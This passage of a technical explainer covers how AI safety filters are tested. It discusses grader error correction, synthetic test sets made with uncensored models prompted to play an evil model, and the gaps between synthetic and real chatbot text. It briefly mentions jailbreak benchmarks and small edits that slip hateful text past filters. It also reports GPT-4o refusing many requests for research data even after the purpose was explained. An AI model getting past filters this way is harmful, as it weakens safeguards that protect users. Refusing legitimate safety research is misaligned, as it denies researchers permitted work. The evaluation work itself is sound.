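At 1% prevalence, the perfect filter appears to miss 84% of harmful responses. For its measured detection rate to reach 95%, labellers could mislabel no more than about 0.05% of the harmless responses. Real labelling errors aren't random, and few people would mark a pancake recipe as harmful, so they would usually distort the detection rate less than this. But when harmful text is rare, it makes sense to recheck every response labelled harmful before calculating the rate.

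### Correcting a grader's count

If a grader's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct its count of harmful responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. The formula rearranges the one for block rates. If a grader has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, it will label a share r = f + p(d − f) of the responses harmful, where p is the true prevalence. Solving for p gives

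p = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the *SARSteer* table, if the human labels are correct, the grader's detection rate is 98.4% (183 of 186) and its false-positive rate is 13.7% (43 of 314). If the same grader labels 20% of a new set harmful, the corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.200 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 7.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the grader's "harmful" labels would be wrong.

The formula uses the false-negative rate as a share of harmful responses and the false-positive rate as a share of harmless ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its grader, but both are shares of all 270 responses. The grader's reported precision implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

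The correction works only if d is larger than f, and it is less reliable when the gap is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of prompts designed to get around models' safeguards, labelled 16.4% of harmful responses safe and 37.9% of safe ones harmful, a gap of 45.7 percentage points between d and f. If it labelled 40% of a set harmful, the corrected estimate would be 4.6%; at 45%, it would be 15.5%. If it labelled less than 37.9% harmful, the estimate would be negative, which usually means the sample was too small or the error rates have changed.

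Some graders are much weaker than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four graders with human labels on 596 responses, and their detection rates range from 6% to 97%. If a grader's detection rate is 6%, the gap can't exceed 6 points.

The grader's error rates must also be the same on the new responses as on the ones used to measure them. Lee and colleagues show that if they are, the correction still works when prevalence changes, which is useful because people often measure a grader's errors on a set with plenty of harmful text. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders' errors vary with the model that wrote the responses and with the category of harm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied graders that mark answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one grader's gap was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09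 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both could make the worse model look better. Anyone comparing two base models should therefore have people label a sample of responses from each.

These samples have to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and that gives the positive label to 30% of a very large test set. They calculate that it takes about 200 human-labelled items to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

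The formula corrects a total without identifying which labels are wrong. A tester can correct a filter's detection rate by applying the formula separately to the responses the filter flagged and the ones it passed. The invented filter from earlier has a detection rate of 80%. In a test scaled up to 2,000 responses, it flags 550, of which 400 are harmful, and passes 1,450, of which 100 are harmful. A grader with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would label 375 of the flagged responses and 225 of the passed ones harmful, so the filter's detection rate would appear to be 62.5% (375 of 600). Correcting each group recovers the true counts of 400 and 100, which give the true rate of 80%.

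This assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often in both groups. If the wording that fools the filter also fools the grader, the grader will miss more of the harmful responses that the filter passed, and even the corrected detection rate will be too high.

### Discarding disputed items

Another way to deal with doubtful labels is to remove those items. For *CircleGuardBench*, White Circle had three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) judge whether each response was harmful and whether the model had refused properly, then removed the responses for which their answers differed. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, although all three models can give the same wrong answer.

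Discarding responses that graders disagree on often removes the borderline ones, where filters are most likely to differ. Suppose a test has 800 clear responses and 200 borderline ones. Two filters each classify 98% of the clear responses correctly, but one gets 80% of the borderline ones right and the other 60%. On the full test they score 94.4% and 90.4%. If the graders disagree on all the borderline responses and the tester discards them, both filters score 98%, and a buyer can't tell from the scores which is better.

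Leaving out borderline text can still be reasonable if the aim is to find filters that fail on easy cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) deliberately uses only clearly harmful and clearly harmless test prompts. The filters' scores will probably be higher than they would be if the set included borderline prompts.

A tester can also keep the disputed items and have people label them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes relabelling items from nine safety datasets with three models. All three agreed on both the label and the type of harm for 20,133 items, and those labels were kept. Human annotators labelled the rest, using strict definitions and worked examples. People may disagree about these items too, so a tester could report results on them separately, along with the annotators' kappa.

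## How synthetic test sets are made

A tester needs harmful responses to measure an output filter's detection rate, but they are hard to collect. Only 46 of Hu and colleagues' 1,250 responses were harmful. At that rate, a tester would have to label about 27,000 responses to find 1,000 harmful ones. Ordinary conversations would yield even fewer, and many of them contain private information. Harmful responses are also risky to publish, because criminals could use a test set full of working instructions. Waibl and colleagues say this is why existing sets contain few harmful responses, and they release their own set only to people who state a research purpose.

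Testers often have a language model write the test text. This lets them decide how many items of each kind to include and apply their own policy from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an input filter, points out that collected datasets often reflect the labelling policy and phrasing of their source.

HateCheck, a 2021 test for hate speech detectors, was made mostly from templates, which are sentences with a blank that a program fills with the name of a group. Template writers know the label in advance, but the sentences are short and similar. For ToxiGen, in 2022, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 example sentences and had it write roughly 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Both sets contain statements about people, not responses to users.

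### From a list of harms to a finished item

A synthetic test set usually starts from a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to cover. Waibl and colleagues use 11 broad categories, including cyberattacks, privacy violations, and a category for cheating and spam. *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and its developers generate text for each subcategory so that the set includes rare kinds of harm.

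The taxonomy also determines how much each kind of harm counts toward the overall score. Waibl and colleagues' test set has 100 harmful responses in each of ten categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 43% of those about cheating and spam, and 82% overall. At the same rate in each category, it would have caught about 65% overall if half of the harmful responses had been about cheating and spam.

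The tester then needs prompts for each category. For the synthetic prompts in *BELLS-O*, a language model read existing examples, sorted them into subtypes and wrote instructions for generating more. The same model then used these instructions to write prompts, 15 at a time. From the second batch on, it was also given a list of everything it had written so far and told not to reuse an idea by changing only the target or the place. After four batches, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best 40 of the 60 prompts in most categories, and people chose 30 of those.

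Most commercial models would refuse these prompts, so testers turn to models without refusal training. Waibl and colleagues used Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, a modified Mistral model that follows instructions regardless of safety. For the harmful responses, they told it to play an evil model and put harm ahead of relevance. A base model whose refusal training fails might write less blatantly harmful responses than these.

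Each item also needs a label. The easiest to get is the label the generator was instructed to produce, but generators don't always follow instructions. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) checks the label with a debate between models. One model, the advocate, always defends the intended label, and a panel of judges has to agree unanimously. If they don't, the generator revises the item to address their objections, and the system discards items that keep failing. Mazza and Levi made their test sets in much the same way as their training data, then had a person verify every test item. Like any method that discards disputed items, the debate may remove borderline ones.

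The harmless items in a test set matter as much as the harmful ones. Suppose a word-list filter flags any text that mentions picking a lock. On a test set of lock-picking guides for burglars and cooking recipes, it would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. If advice from locksmiths replaced the recipes, its false-positive rate could be 100%.

Some developers generate harmless items to match the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs every harmful subcategory with generated harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models, each of which writes pairs of risky and similar-looking harmless items, with separate instructions for input and output filters. These pairs are training data, but the same method could produce a test set. Using many models also makes a filter less likely to learn one model's writing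 style.

### The BELLS-O test

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were purpose-built filters, and others were general models given a short instruction to classify a text as harmful or not. In the tests of ordinary harmful text, 24 systems classified prompts and 23 classified responses. The remaining systems were included only in separate tests of attacks on safeguards.

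The prompt set contains 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The team wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, took 420 from existing safety datasets and generated 380. Two authors approved every prompt in the set.

The response set contains 1,300 pairs, each with one of these prompts and a machine-written response. It leaves out the 100 hate speech prompts. Most of those were statements, not requests, and the model tended to agree with them without adding harmful information, which gave an output filter little to detect. Many operators would still want a filter to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a hateful statement, but this set doesn't test for that.

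People checked the responses less thoroughly than the prompts. One author read 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs, 20 from each category, and people confirmed all 300 harmless pairs. The author checked that the harmful responses made sense, fitted their category and were explicitly harmful, but not that the instructions in them would work. If the 200 were a random sample and contained no mistakes, up to about 1.5% of the harmful labels could still be wrong, which is close to the 1.8-percentage-point spread in detection rates among the top five systems.

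The table below gives results on the responses for those five systems and four others:

| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% |
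| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences in detection among the top five is statistically significant. Qwen3Guard, an open filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict setting counts controversial texts as harmful. When Waibl and colleagues counted only unsafe texts as harmful, its detection rate fell to 88.8%.

The near-zero false-positive rates come from a test set with no borderline items. Its harmless pairs are everyday requests with harmless responses. Even for text this easy, if a filter raises no false alarms in 300 items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, a service that produces a million harmless responses a day would block 13,000 of them.

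The set also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmful response and every harmless prompt with a harmless one, so it has no safe responses to harmful prompts. A filter that reads both could classify every pair correctly by looking only at the prompt, so a high score doesn't show that it could recognize a refusal as safe. Some systems did use the responses, though. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 65% of the harmful prompts but 92% of the harmful responses.

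### Generator fingerprints

In the first run on the prompt set, Ministral 3B, a small general model from Mistral, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and led by a wide margin. Because a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, Waibl and colleagues suspected a fingerprint, a statistical pattern in a model's writing that related models can detect. Such a pattern could raise the detection rate without causing false alarms, because the team had generated only harmful prompts and text in the generator's style was therefore always harmful.

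To remove the pattern, they trained a second model to reverse the generator's style. They had Dolphin Mistral rewrite each of about 7,000 human-written texts in three ways, and the second model learned to turn the rewrites back into something closer to the originals. They then ran the 380 synthetic prompts through this paraphraser and tested the filters again.

After the 380 synthetic prompts were paraphrased, Ministral's detection rate on all 1,100 harmful prompts fell from about 97% to about 94%. The other 720 prompts hadn't changed, so Ministral missed about 33 more of the synthetic ones, a drop of roughly 9 percentage points on those prompts. No other system's score changed much, which makes it less likely that paraphrasing made the prompts harder for every system.

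This is reasonable evidence that a filter can score higher when it resembles the model that wrote its test. But the evidence comes from one filter in an early run, and the effect may not apply to a whole family of models. The final results include three other filters from the Mistral family: Mistral Large 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral. If they were in the first run too, their scores barely changed between that run and the final results.

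Paraphrasing can also change what a prompt asks for. One synthetic prompt asked how to set up a shell company in a tax haven to hide income. The paraphrase asked for an anonymous offshore company "for money laundering purposes", which makes the criminal intent easier to detect. A change in score after paraphrasing can therefore reflect a change in meaning as well as style.

The final prompt set contains both synthetic prompts and prompts from other sources, which allows a second check. After paraphrasing, the synthetic prompts were slightly easier for 20 of 24 systems, with a median advantage of 2.8 percentage points across all 24. The Mistral family's advantage ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points, so there was no sign that it benefited more than other systems. The mix of topics probably explains part of the overall difference, because the synthetic prompts include more about harm to minors, the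 category with the highest average detection rate. Given the average rates for each category, this mix alone would make the synthetic prompts about 0.8 points easier.

Two Claude models had the largest gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 77% of the synthetic prompts and 58% of the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 82% and 70%. Haiku had helped choose the synthetic prompts, so it may have favoured ones that Claude models easily recognize as harmful. It was also instructed to reject vague and trivial prompts, which could have had a similar effect. Paraphrasing the prompts wouldn't remove any bias that came from how Haiku selected them.

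No such comparison is possible for the responses, because Dolphin Mistral wrote all of them and the set has none from people or from models in ordinary use. Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the responses with a different model, based on Meta's Llama 2. They assume this weakened Dolphin Mistral's fingerprint but haven't measured whether it did. The paraphraser also removed some hedges, which could make the harmful responses easier to detect.

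Ministral has the highest detection rate on these responses too. That could be due to skill, a remaining fingerprint or a tendency to flag too much, which its false-positive rate of 6.9% suggests is possible. A general Mistral style can't be the whole explanation, because Dolphin Mistral wrote the harmless responses as well. However, it wrote the harmless ones under its standard instructions and the harmful ones while playing an evil model, so a filter could be reacting to the evil persona's manner. Testing the same filters on harmful responses from several unrelated models would help separate these explanations.

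### Generating from a written constitution

Developers can also generate text from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what a filter should block and allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* for the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built. In their chemical weapons example, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but prohibit helping to purify restricted ones.

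The team starts with a helpful-only model, which was trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes prompts that cover the rules, then both harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. Another model removes accidental refusals. The team then varies the text by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known tricks for getting around safeguards. They also add harmless text collected from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations. They train two filters on this data, one for prompts and one for responses. If the policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

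The method is convenient for making tests too, but a filter's training text and test text may then come from the same source. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a single collection of about 1.26 million prompts, split into training, evaluation and test parts. Such a split can keep identical prompts out of the test, but the training and test parts still share the generator's patterns and any gaps in the rules. If the constitution doesn't mention forged prescriptions, the filter may never be trained on an example, and the test won't reveal the problem. The stronger evidence in *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore comes from seven public sets of prompts, on which the smaller filter averaged a detection rate of about 90.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

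Mazza and Levi's results give some idea of how much a shared method matters. They trained filters to enforce specific rules, such as never revealing the GPS coordinates of employees, on customer-service dialogues, AI-written plans and health questions with answers. They generated the training and test items separately, from different starting examples, and also tested the filters on items that people had collected or written. The table gives the accuracy (the share of items classified correctly) of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after training on the synthetic data:

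| Task | Human-curated items: before | After | Synthetic items: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 60% | 93% |
| Protecting employees' privacy | 70% | 87% | 85% | 98% |
| Following planning instructions | 52% | 93% | 53% | 98% |
| Health compliance | 80% | 89% | 91% | 99% |

On average, training raised accuracy by about 28 percentage points on the human-curated items and 25 on the synthetic ones. If the filter had mainly learned patterns specific to the generator's text, the gain should have been larger on the synthetic items. The shared method therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the benefit of training for these narrow rules. The human-curated sets have only 112 to 200 items each, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

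The synthetic items were still easier in two of the four tasks, privacy and health, where all seven systems without this training also scored higher on them. Training improved the health filter on the human-curated items too, but a developer who tested it only on synthetic items would report an error rate of 1%, compared with 11% on the human-curated ones.

### Generating text from personas

A model given the same instruction many times tends to produce similar text. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by giving the model a different persona each time. Their work covers Reddit comments rather than chatbot responses, so it is only indirect evidence about output filters.

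Each persona combines an identity with a harmful strategy. GPT-4o invents the identity from a real discussion thread and a few randomly chosen forums. The identity includes a short biography, interests, areas of knowledge and the usual length of the person's comments. The strategy, such as raising a sensitive topic to shock people, comes with a description and examples. A language model receives the persona and a thread, then writes a reply to the thread's last comment. Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 comments with each of three models.

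Personas made the text more varied. The number of different words in Llama 3.1's trolling comments rose from 4,044 without personas to 6,776 with them, and GPT-4o's vocabulary grew from 4,707 words to 6,902.

To check the labels, five people each judged the same 100 comments by GPT-4o, half written as trolling and half written under instructions to be helpful and non-toxic. Individual judgements matched the intended labels 88.8% of the time, and the majority verdict matched for 96 comments. The five annotators agreed with one another at a multi-rater kappa of 0.70. These are good results, but telling a troll from someone who is trying to be helpful is fairly easy. The check doesn't show how well people could tell the trolling from ordinary sarcasm or rudeness.

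Lee and colleagues ran four existing filters on two sets of GPT-4o's comments, one based on trolling strategies and one on categories of abuse. They set the filters' threshold at 0.2 instead of the more common 0.5.

| Filter | Trolling comments detected | Abusive comments detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 18.3% | 37.2% |
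| Google's Perspective API | 19.9% | 65.6% |
| Average | 13.5% | 31.1% |

The same filters averaged 24% and 29% on two older sets of trolling comments, and 63% on the older set of abusive comments that supplied the categories. The generated comments were therefore harder to detect than comparable text in existing sets.

Filters may miss some synthetic abuse because the models that wrote it had refusal training. GPT-4o refused every request for abusive comments until Lee and colleagues explained that the text was for online safety research, and even then it refused 43.5% of them. The comments it wrote may have been milder than real abuse, and so harder to detect. But refusals don't fully explain the misses, because a DeepSeek model given the same explanation refused only 8.5% of the requests, and the filters caught only 34.5% of its abusive comments.

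The trolling results also depend on a broad definition of harm, which includes misleading people and repeatedly changing the subject. In one example, the model compares Korean pop stars' usernames to those of North Korean hackers. A filter for violence, hate and crime could correctly pass many such comments under its own policy. The older trolling sets have the same problem, so the drop in detection rate from 24% and 29% on those sets to 13.5% on the new one is better evidence that the new comments are difficult than the low rate alone.

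## How synthetic text differs from real text

Filters did worse on the comments that Lee and colleagues generated than on those in older collections, but most did slightly better on the synthetic prompts of Waibl and colleagues than on the team's other prompts. Synthetic text is therefore neither easier nor harder to filter in general. Its effect on a score depends on how it differs from the text the filter will process in use.

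Language models write both the synthetic text used to test an output filter and the real text it screens, but the two differ in which model wrote them and under what conditions. A tester's generator may write harmful text when instructed to, while a deployed model may produce it halfway through an otherwise careful answer. Most published comparisons of synthetic and natural text use people's posts or prompts as the natural text, so they provide only indirect evidence about output filters.

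### Collections of real conversations

WildChat holds about 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators gave people free access in exchange for the logs, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users had to consent twice. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from links that people had shared publicly.

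Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot use. WildChat's users knew about the recording, and people who share a link choose a conversation they are willing to show. Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service over their collection and compared the results with published figures for WildChat and another large collection:

| Collection | Users' messages flagged | Models' responses flagged |
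|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| WildChat | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Users' messages are flagged twice as often in WildChat as in ShareChat, so results on one collection of natural text may not hold for another. Flag rates also depend on the filter. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 4.1% of users' messages in ShareChat but only 1.6% of responses, whereas OpenAI's service flagged the two about equally often. Without human labels, we can't tell which filter was right.

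Real responses also go out of date. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained classifiers to distinguish WildChat conversations from simulated ones in which a newer model played the assistant. When the input included the assistant's turns, the classifiers separated the two perfectly, because the assistants wrote in different styles. WildChat's responses are real, but they may poorly represent what a current model writes.

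A tester can instead send prompts to a current model and collect its responses. Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with external filtering switched off. Their set is closer to the text output filters check today. However, it contains only single-turn English conversations, without the standing instructions companies normally give their chatbots.

### Feature by feature

Synthetic sets often contain equal numbers of items for each kind of harm, but real use is spread unevenly across topics. In ShareChat, about 40% of requests are for information and 12% are for technical help. An even mix can raise or lower the detection rate, depending on which harms the filter detects best. In the earlier example with Llama Guard 4, a different mix changed the detection rate on responses by about 17 percentage points. Harmless test items about everyday subjects probably make false positives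 look rarer than they are, because they leave out the medical and technical questions that resemble harmful ones.

Generated text tends to be more explicit about harm than real text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes generated prompts as often too clean, too uniform and too open about the harm, and its developers base each one on an existing prompt to counter this. Openly stated harm should be easier to detect in both prompts and responses.

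Crude wording can cause false positives as well. *HateBench* (2025) tests hate speech filters on statements that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Among the harmless statements, 53% of those by GPT-4 contained profanity, compared with 17% of those by GPT-3.5. Google's Perspective API wrongly flagged about 54% of GPT-4's harmless statements and 19% of GPT-3.5's. Both sets are synthetic, so the choice of generator alone can greatly change the false-positive rate.

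The statements in *HateBench* are also short, at 66 words on average, while responses in ShareChat average 1,115 tokens. A harmful passage is easier to miss in a long response, and a long harmless response gives the filter more text to flag wrongly, so short test items probably make both kinds of error look rarer than they are. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that filters caught fewer harmful passages in users' input when long harmless text surrounded them, and that checking the input in shorter pieces recovered part of the loss. The same could happen with responses, which the experiment didn't test.

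Spelling matters mainly for input filters. Users make typing errors, but generators rarely do unless a tester asks for them, so filters probably detect a larger share of harmful prompts when the prompts are synthetic. Deployed models also spell well, except when they quote or imitate the user. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that small deliberate changes can get hateful text past filters, but changes chosen to defeat a filter are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary typing errors.

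Many test sets are entirely in English, but ShareChat covers 95 languages and is only 62% English and 18% Japanese. Filters have usually had more English training data, so an English-only test probably overstates detection in other languages. It could overstate or understate false positives. Becker and colleagues cite a test that found persistent failures on slang and implicit hate in Southeast Asian languages, but it covered hate speech in general rather than chatbot responses.

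Conversations in ShareChat average 4.6 turns, while many synthetic items have only one prompt and one response. Filters are likely to miss more harmful responses when the harm depends on something said earlier. Harm may also be more common in later turns. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models for behaviours such as flattery and encouraging emotional dependence, and found higher violation rates in later turns than in opening ones. The study used conversations picked as likely to trigger violations, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and it didn't test whether a filter would catch the violations.

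Testers also tend to remove ambiguous items, which should raise detection and lower false positives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on users' prompts. The filters were wrong in 89% of their judgements on prompts near the edge of the policy, compared with 17% on ordinary harmless prompts, but the 89% figure comes from only ten prompts.

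Generated text is also often less varied. *HateBench* maps texts by their features and shows that people's posts are more scattered than models' statements. Low variety can raise or lower a filter's score, and it also makes the score less certain than it looks. Chu and colleagues, for example, had a model write five answers to each of 50 questions in every category of harm. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful responses based on only 50 ideas, and the filter either catches every version of an idea or misses them all. At a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, as for 50 items, instead of the 3 points expected for 1,000.

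### ToxicChat

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test filters on what people actually type to a chatbot. They sampled opening prompts from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. After cleaning, they had 10,166 prompts, of which more than 99% were in English and 7.1% were toxic. To save work, they treated prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them, and they tested filters only on the prompts that people had labelled.

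Well-known filters of the time missed most of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% and the Perspective API 2.7%, although most of the prompts they flagged were toxic.

Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model separately on each of six older datasets and tested every version on ToxicChat's prompts. They compared the versions by F1, a score that combines precision P with the detection rate, or recall, R:

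F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both P and R are high, and it changes with prevalence because precision does. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100 for four of the older datasets, all six combined and ToxicChat's own training prompts:

| Training data | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 19.0% | 57.1% | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (model-written statements) | 61.3% | 20.4% | 30.5 |
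| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 67.5% | 36.9% | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of earlier chatbots) | 46.7% | 59.5% | 51.6 |
| All six older datasets | 37.2% | 50.2% | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 72.1 |

A version of the classifier trained on film reviews scored 0. The version trained on ToxiGen's synthetic statements caught most of the toxic prompts, but about four in five of its flags were wrong. The best of the older datasets came from conversations with chatbots, which suggests that the setting matters. But the version trained on ToxicChat also learned from labels by the people who labelled the test prompts, so part of its lead may come from learning their labelling policy.

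Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict toxicity labels from Vicuna's responses alone, and its F1 was 63.3. The labels describe the prompts, so a response that politely declined a toxic prompt would still count as toxic. The score therefore doesn't measure how well an output filter would detect toxic responses.

ToxicChat is still in use. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on it, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores of 26 for Llama Guard 4, 30 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 51 for a filter from Nvidia. These scores are low for filters built well after the set appeared, but missed harm may not be the only reason. *CourtGuard*, which rechecked the labels, attributes many disagreements to the difference between judging what the user wanted and judging what the chatbot wrote.

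### The same posts in a model's words

Researchers can isolate style by having a model rewrite real text without changing its meaning. Chu and colleagues did this to check whether synthetic data had distorted their results. In their main study, they tested whether chat models would carry out harmless tasks, such as translation, on harmful text that the user supplied.

Researchers took 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and had language models without refusal training rewrite them. OpenAI's moderation service still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The researchers then gave nine chat models these 184 rewrites and their originals, with nine tasks for each text, and counted the tasks that produced a harmful response. The differences between originals and rewrites were small and not statistically significant. Vicuna had the largest difference, with an average of 4.10 harmful responses per original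 post and 4.01 per rewrite. For GPT-5.2, the averages were 3.27 and 3.20.

The comparison suggests that style made little difference to how chat models behaved. Each rewrite was meant to keep the original's meaning, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a different mix of topics.

Chu and colleagues don't measure a filter's detection rate either. Their closest result comes from the selection step, where the moderation service flagged all 200 originals but only 92% of the rewrites. Either it missed 16 harmful rewrites, or the rewriting had removed the harm. They dropped those 16 pairs, which left only pairs where the change of style had not affected the service's decision. They had also started with posts that the service flagged, so they couldn't find posts that it missed but would have flagged if a model had reworded them.

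### Public prompts and new ones

Young found a much larger difference between two groups of prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Young suggests contamination as an explanation. The filters' training data may have included the public prompts or close copies of them, so the filters could have learned those examples without learning to recognize harm in general. This is plausible because developers often train on public safety data.

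But the two groups also had different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that passed nearly everything would score much better on the public group. Young reports each filter's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless ones, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts it caught in each group:

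| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 26-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts. The model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new groups. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can't explain it.

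Many public prompts state a harmful aim openly, while most of the new prompts leave it implicit in a plausible professional question. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many policies would allow that question, so a filter that passed it might be following its own policy correctly. Young also wrote the prompts to test kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed, so they aren't a sample of what users ask.

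Results within the public group suggest that error rates depend heavily on the kind of prompt. Across all the filters, error rates were 9–28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but 55–57% on two other public collections of attempts to get around safeguards. Developers had access to all of these prompts, so public availability didn't guarantee a low error rate.

Contamination may still account for part of Qwen3Guard's drop, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. To find out how much it contributes, a tester could write new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness and format. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, contamination would be a poor explanation.

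The two studies are compatible. Chu and colleagues changed the wording and kept the meaning, while Young changed the prompts' topics, directness and novelty all at once. Together they give some reason to worry more about the requests in synthetic text than about its style, but one study measured chat models and the other input filters.

### From a good score to good performance in use

A developer may argue that an output filter does well on synthetic text, so it will do well in use. The argument needs at least these premises:

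1. The test responses resemble the deployed model's responses.
2. Any remaining differences in style don't change the filter's decisions.
3. The test covers the topics, lengths and borderline cases that occur in use, in similar proportions.
4. The threshold and the policy behind the labels are the same in the test as in use.

Even if all four hold, precision will still depend on prevalence. You can verify the fourth by checking the set-up, but the others need evidence.

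A tester can check how closely synthetic text resembles real text by training a classifier to tell them apart. Gul and colleagues did this for users' turns, using the non-toxic part of WildChat. They used three classifiers and counted a simulated conversation as natural if at least one classified it as real. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model told to act as a user, met this standard 10.2% of the time, and a model they had trained for the purpose met it 71.8% of the time.

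People are less reliable judges. For part of their test set, Huang and colleagues had models rewrite WildChat messages, then showed seven annotators pairs of real and rewritten messages. When the rewrite had passed an automatic check for naturalness, the annotators picked the real message 29% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they seem to have noticed a difference and misread it, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they couldn't tell the messages apart.

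A filter's results on synthetic text may still hold for real text even if a classifier can tell the two apart. For example, a classifier could separate two models' responses perfectly because only one model uses bullet points, but the filter might ignore bullet points.

Paired rewriting is a direct test of whether style affects the filter. A tester would take harmful responses from the deployed model, have the test generator rewrite them, check that the rewrites are still harmful, and run the filter on both versions. The tester should compare the two detection rates and also count the pairs on which the filter's decisions differ. Suppose the filter catches both versions in 150 of 200 pairs, only the original in 20, only the rewrite in 20, and neither in 10. Both detection rates are 85%, but the style changed the decision in a fifth of the pairs.

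Checking coverage requires a comparison with production traffic, which privacy rules may prevent testers from reading. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a way around this at Microsoft. Inside the protected system, a language model describes each user's request along 21 dimensions, such as intent, formality and length. Only the descriptions leave the system. For each dimension, the team measures the distance d between the distributions in production and in the test set, then compares it with the average distance d₀ after randomly shuffling the test set's proportions:

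alignment = 1 − d / d₀

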